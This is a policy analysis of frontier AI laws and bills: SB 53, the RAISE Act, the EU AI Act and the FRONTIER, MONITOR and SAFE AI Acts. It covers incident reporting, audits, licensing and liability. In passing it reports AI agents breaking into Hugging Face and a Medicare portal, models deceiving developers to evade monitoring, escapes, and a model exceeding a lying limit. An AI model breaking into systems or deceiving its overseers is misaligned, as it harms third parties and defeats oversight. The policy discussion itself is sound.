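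Most of the companies in Wang and colleagues' study scored zero for protecting their model weights, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was careless or just kept its practices private. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, large developers must now publish how they secure unreleased weights. They may redact details that would help a thief, but they must still address the subject.

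An auditor hired under the accord can warn a board that a model is dangerous but can't stop the board from releasing it. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market. California, New York and Illinois gave their officials no such power, so a company that files the required documents can release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as the company's framework allows the release.

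States can also fine a company when nobody has been hurt. California can do so when a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement about compliance. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can bring such a case. If that office is too busy or unwilling to act, nobody else can enforce these duties.

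California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, since Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business, a company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it were sure to be caught. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would come to about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's current revenue. Facing that fine, the company would save money by staying silent about the same incident only if the chance of discovery were below 0.25%. California can fine each violation separately, and a company also loses trust when a cover-up comes out, but the fine by itself is unlikely to deter a frontier developer.

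### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding. When xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's limit on lying, it broke no frontier AI law. Had it released the model five months later, under SB 53, the Attorney General could have asked a court to fine it. The court would have had to decide whether the limit applied to coding models, which xAI denied.

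However, the duty only holds a company to its own promises. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that risks a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, which may be why Anthropic kept its detailed commitments out of the framework it published to satisfy the law.

Congress could fix this by setting a minimum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for every framework.

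Vague wording can also help companies avoid penalties. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, so the dispute over whether it had followed its Preparedness Framework may also have involved California law. A judge would have to interpret the framework before deciding whether to fine OpenAI, and the Attorney General does not appear to have asked one to. No penalty under the act seems to have become public in its first eleven months. Companies may be complying, the state may be negotiating in private, or nobody may be checking.

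California also splits enforcement between two offices. The state's emergency services agency receives incident reports and has to notice any problem, but the power to sue belongs to the Attorney General. New York has no enforcement record yet because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. When the European Commission made its first formal requests in August, more than 30 companies still hadn't published training-data summaries, a year after the duty to do so began for new models.

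### Evidence for lawsuits

These laws also help people who sue. A victim claiming negligence has to show what a reasonable company would have done, and a published framework gives the court a standard that the company wrote itself. A pre-release report on a model's risks helps prove that the company could have foreseen the harm, and an incident report records when the company learned of the incident.

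Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, so a victim would probably have to get them from the company after suing. The act also gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it but doesn't define "discover", so a company could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until its investigation ended.

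Employees can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and this provision, unlike the rest of the act, lets them sue. Once an employee shows that retaliation is more likely than not, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court can award legal fees. But the provision covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

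Connecticut has adopted only this part of the approach. Its law focuses on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. By contrast, the federal bill introduced in July gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

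### Incidents that nobody has to report

California's definition of a critical safety incident probably leaves out the best-known incidents of 2026. Loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. Those break-ins would be reportable only if they fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its own developer to get round safety controls.

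OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, that would have been too late under both California's 15-day limit and New York's three-day limit. Even a prompt report would have gone to state officials, though, not to the organisation whose system the agent had entered.

The EU's rules have similar gaps. Developers of the most advanced models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The AI Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't clearly cover a model's escape that causes none of these harms, even though such an escape would be a valuable warning.

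The Act sets no deadline in days for these developers. The voluntary code sets deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for several other harms, but it binds only companies that have signed its safety chapter. Meta hasn't, so it can argue about what counts as "undue" delay. Another problem is that the duty falls on the model's developer, which may never see harm that happens inside a customer's product.

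A bill can fail to cover even the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill may not cover it.

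The July text of the FRONTIER Act does better. It would require a developer to treat any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is harmed. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring would also count, except in tests designed to provoke that deception, which is a much narrower exception than one for all testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft had left deception out, so the sponsors closed that gap within weeks.

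### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act now competes with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the checking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

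| | FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block | Approval required for every advanced model | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
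| Liability to victims | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

FRONTIER depends on audits, and its July text sets requirements according to a developer's revenue and AI spending, both measured over three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need an independent audit every year of whether it had followed its framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. A laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would face neither requirement, the same flaw as in California's revenue test.

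The July version of the bill let the Commerce Secretary suspend development only when there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses earlier. That is reasonable, since an auditor might find poor security a year before anyone exploits it.

MONITOR relies on prior approval, which would prevent some harms that no audit or lawsuit could. But the evidence about waiting for approval also applies most directly to this system, because every release would have to pass through one office.

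SAFE AI combines federal standards with liability. It would also let officials require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep AI research under human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They call SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but regret that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

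None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a large change since the summer. FRONTIER's July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that FRONTIER grew out of the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

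Leaving state laws in force may lose votes. Preemption was the part of the bargain the technology industry liked most, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, has not joined the revised one. Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind SAFE AI, sees room for states as an advantage, saying it lets Utah set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

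### When the regulator knows less

Requiring approval before release protects the public only if officials can evaluate each model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, approve models before release. The requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

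Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and one team of testers needs a month for each model. The team can test only 12 of the 30. Officials can then delay the other 18 for reasons unrelated to danger, or approve them untested. Two more teams could test the rest, so the problem is partly a lack of money. Because there are only about five leading developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

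More staff won't help where nobody knows how to measure the risk. FRONTIER's July text defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is expected to bring $5 billion of benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster, it passes when the chance of disaster is 0.1%, an expected harm of $1 billion, and fails when the chance is 1%, an expected harm of $10 billion. Two honest verifiers could easily make estimates that far apart and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

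The bill would require the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That should discourage carelessness, but someone still has to recognise the failure, and if the disaster never happens, nobody learns whether the 0.1% figure was right.

### Paperwork without information

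Officials can also learn little or nothing about the danger from a required document. A company can describe its approach to all ten of California's topics in language that would fit any of its competitors. It doesn't write down everything it knows because nothing rewards it for doing so.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information, suggests offering companies a choice that reveals what they know. A regulator could let a developer either delay its release for three months of outside testing or release at once and pledge to pay $10 billion if a serious incident follows within a year.

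If the delay from testing costs $100 million, a developer that puts the chance of an incident at 0.2% expects the pledge to cost it $20 million, so it takes the pledge. A developer that puts the chance at 3% expects the pledge to cost $300 million, so it chooses testing. Neither has to write an honest account of its risk, and the testers can spend their time on the models that their own developers consider riskier.

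The scheme has the same weakness as liability. A company that can't pay $10 billion risks less than it pledges, and an overconfident company will pledge when it should test. The scheme also depends on the developer knowing roughly how dangerous its model is, which this year's incidents put in doubt. It would probably work best alongside basic testing of every model, and for harms that are serious but not ruinous.

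### Rules that date

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the computation threshold in SB 53, so the act already seems out of date in one respect. Its duties to publish a report with each new model and to report incidents apply to frontier models, so most releases from one of the three leading American developers may be exempt from both.

From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. FRONTIER's July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds without going back to Congress, but not lower them. Its drafters were evidently worried about covering harmless companies as computing got cheaper. If developers built more capable models with less computation, officials would need a new act of Congress to lower the thresholds.

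Legislatures can move quickly. FRONTIER's sponsors went from a 269-page discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* praises. But passing a law and starting to enforce it take longer. If Congress passed SAFE AI in January 2027, most of its provisions would take effect in mid-2028, so its drafters would have to predict which dangers would matter by then.

### Industry influence

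In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If a company that wants the industry to slow down proposes such rules, companies less interested in safety are unlikely to propose better ones.

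The lobbying doesn't seem to have worked so far, because the bills that followed are stronger. But the greater danger of capture comes after a law has passed, when the public loses interest and officials start writing the details. FRONTIER would leave much to that stage, including the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and what companies may black out. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, so lobbyists could ask to exempt more companies, but safety groups could not get more companies covered.

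Companies have also asked for strict rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly advocated licensing for powerful models. A company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily than a new rival can, so an established company's support is weak evidence that a rule is good for the public.

### Who controls the power to block

A government that can stop dangerous models also has power over the companies that make them, and two cases in the United States already show how an administration might use that power. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's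 request. Officials cleared a wider launch about two weeks later.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amounted to licensing without a law from Congress. The centre, a liberal think tank, accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and it never published the framework it uses to judge new models. The centre warns that a president could use such a system to secretly give one party early access to a model before an election, or to hold back a company's release while letting a competitor's through.

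The administration did all of this without a frontier AI statute, by using export law and companies' fear of what might happen if they refused. A critic of regulation could take this as a reason not to give officials a blocking power, but refusing to legislate would leave the power they already have in place, with no rules about when to use it. A new statute would help only if its limits also applied to the older powers, so the centre wants those limits to cover any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government relies on.

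It proposes mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote of Congress to override a decision. Judicial review is the most useful of these, but it has to be fast, because a company may replace a model before an ordinary lawsuit ends. An override is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A block that expired after 30 days unless a judge renewed it would avoid that problem and make the government prove its case.

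Disclosure is harder when the reason for a block is a secret weakness in other people's software. Officials could show a judge the evidence in private and publish only the decision and its legal basis.

### Following the rules as a defence

Companies that face new rules often ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Courts don't normally excuse a company just because it followed the law, but a legislature can give compliance more weight.

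Suppose a company has done everything the rules require and could prevent $10 million of expected harm by spending $3 million more. If it is fully liable, it will buy the precaution. If compliance is a complete defence, it won't, because it would never have to pay for the harm. If compliance halves the victims' chance of winning, the precaution still saves the company $5 million in expected damages, so it will buy it. Under this partial defence, the company would skip a worthwhile precaution only if it cost more than half the harm it prevented.

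A partial defence can also persuade companies to accept checks that the law doesn't require. California took this approach in its two audit laws of September 2026. To keep auditors independent, one of them, AB 1405, bars them from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must register from 2029, though Mondaq reports that Newsom has since brought some deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year. How well this works will depend on how much weight judges give to an audit, which nobody yet knows.

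Medical devices show how a legal defence can depend on how thoroughly regulators reviewed a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when the FDA has fully approved a device, patients generally can't bring state claims that its design or warnings were unsafe. Devices that reach the market through the FDA's lighter review don't usually get this protection. So when the FDA moves a type of device into a less regulated class, its makers tend to escape the long review but face more lawsuits. This helps explain why Rogers found no increase in severe injuries after such changes.

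### Laws that would shield developers

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have given developers much of the protection that *Riegel* gives device makers, but without the review that justifies it. No official would have had to find that the developers' published safety plans were adequate.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developer publishes how the model works and where it fails. This makes some sense because a doctor, unlike most patients, can check an answer. But a doctor can't inspect the model for hidden faults, and the bill would leave the doctor to pay for mistakes that only the developer could have prevented.

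State legislators have mostly not changed the rules for lawsuits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, bills on frontier AI focused more on transparency and less on liability. In Congress, however, a House Democrat released draft legislation in October 2026 to help people harmed by AI claim damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

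The MONITOR Act could reopen the question, because a company with a government-approved model will probably argue, as Medtronic did, that a jury shouldn't second-guess the approval. If Congress adopts licensing, it should state whether people harmed by a licensed model can still sue. Otherwise, if an administration approves a favoured company's model too easily, the approval might also stop people harmed by the model from suing.
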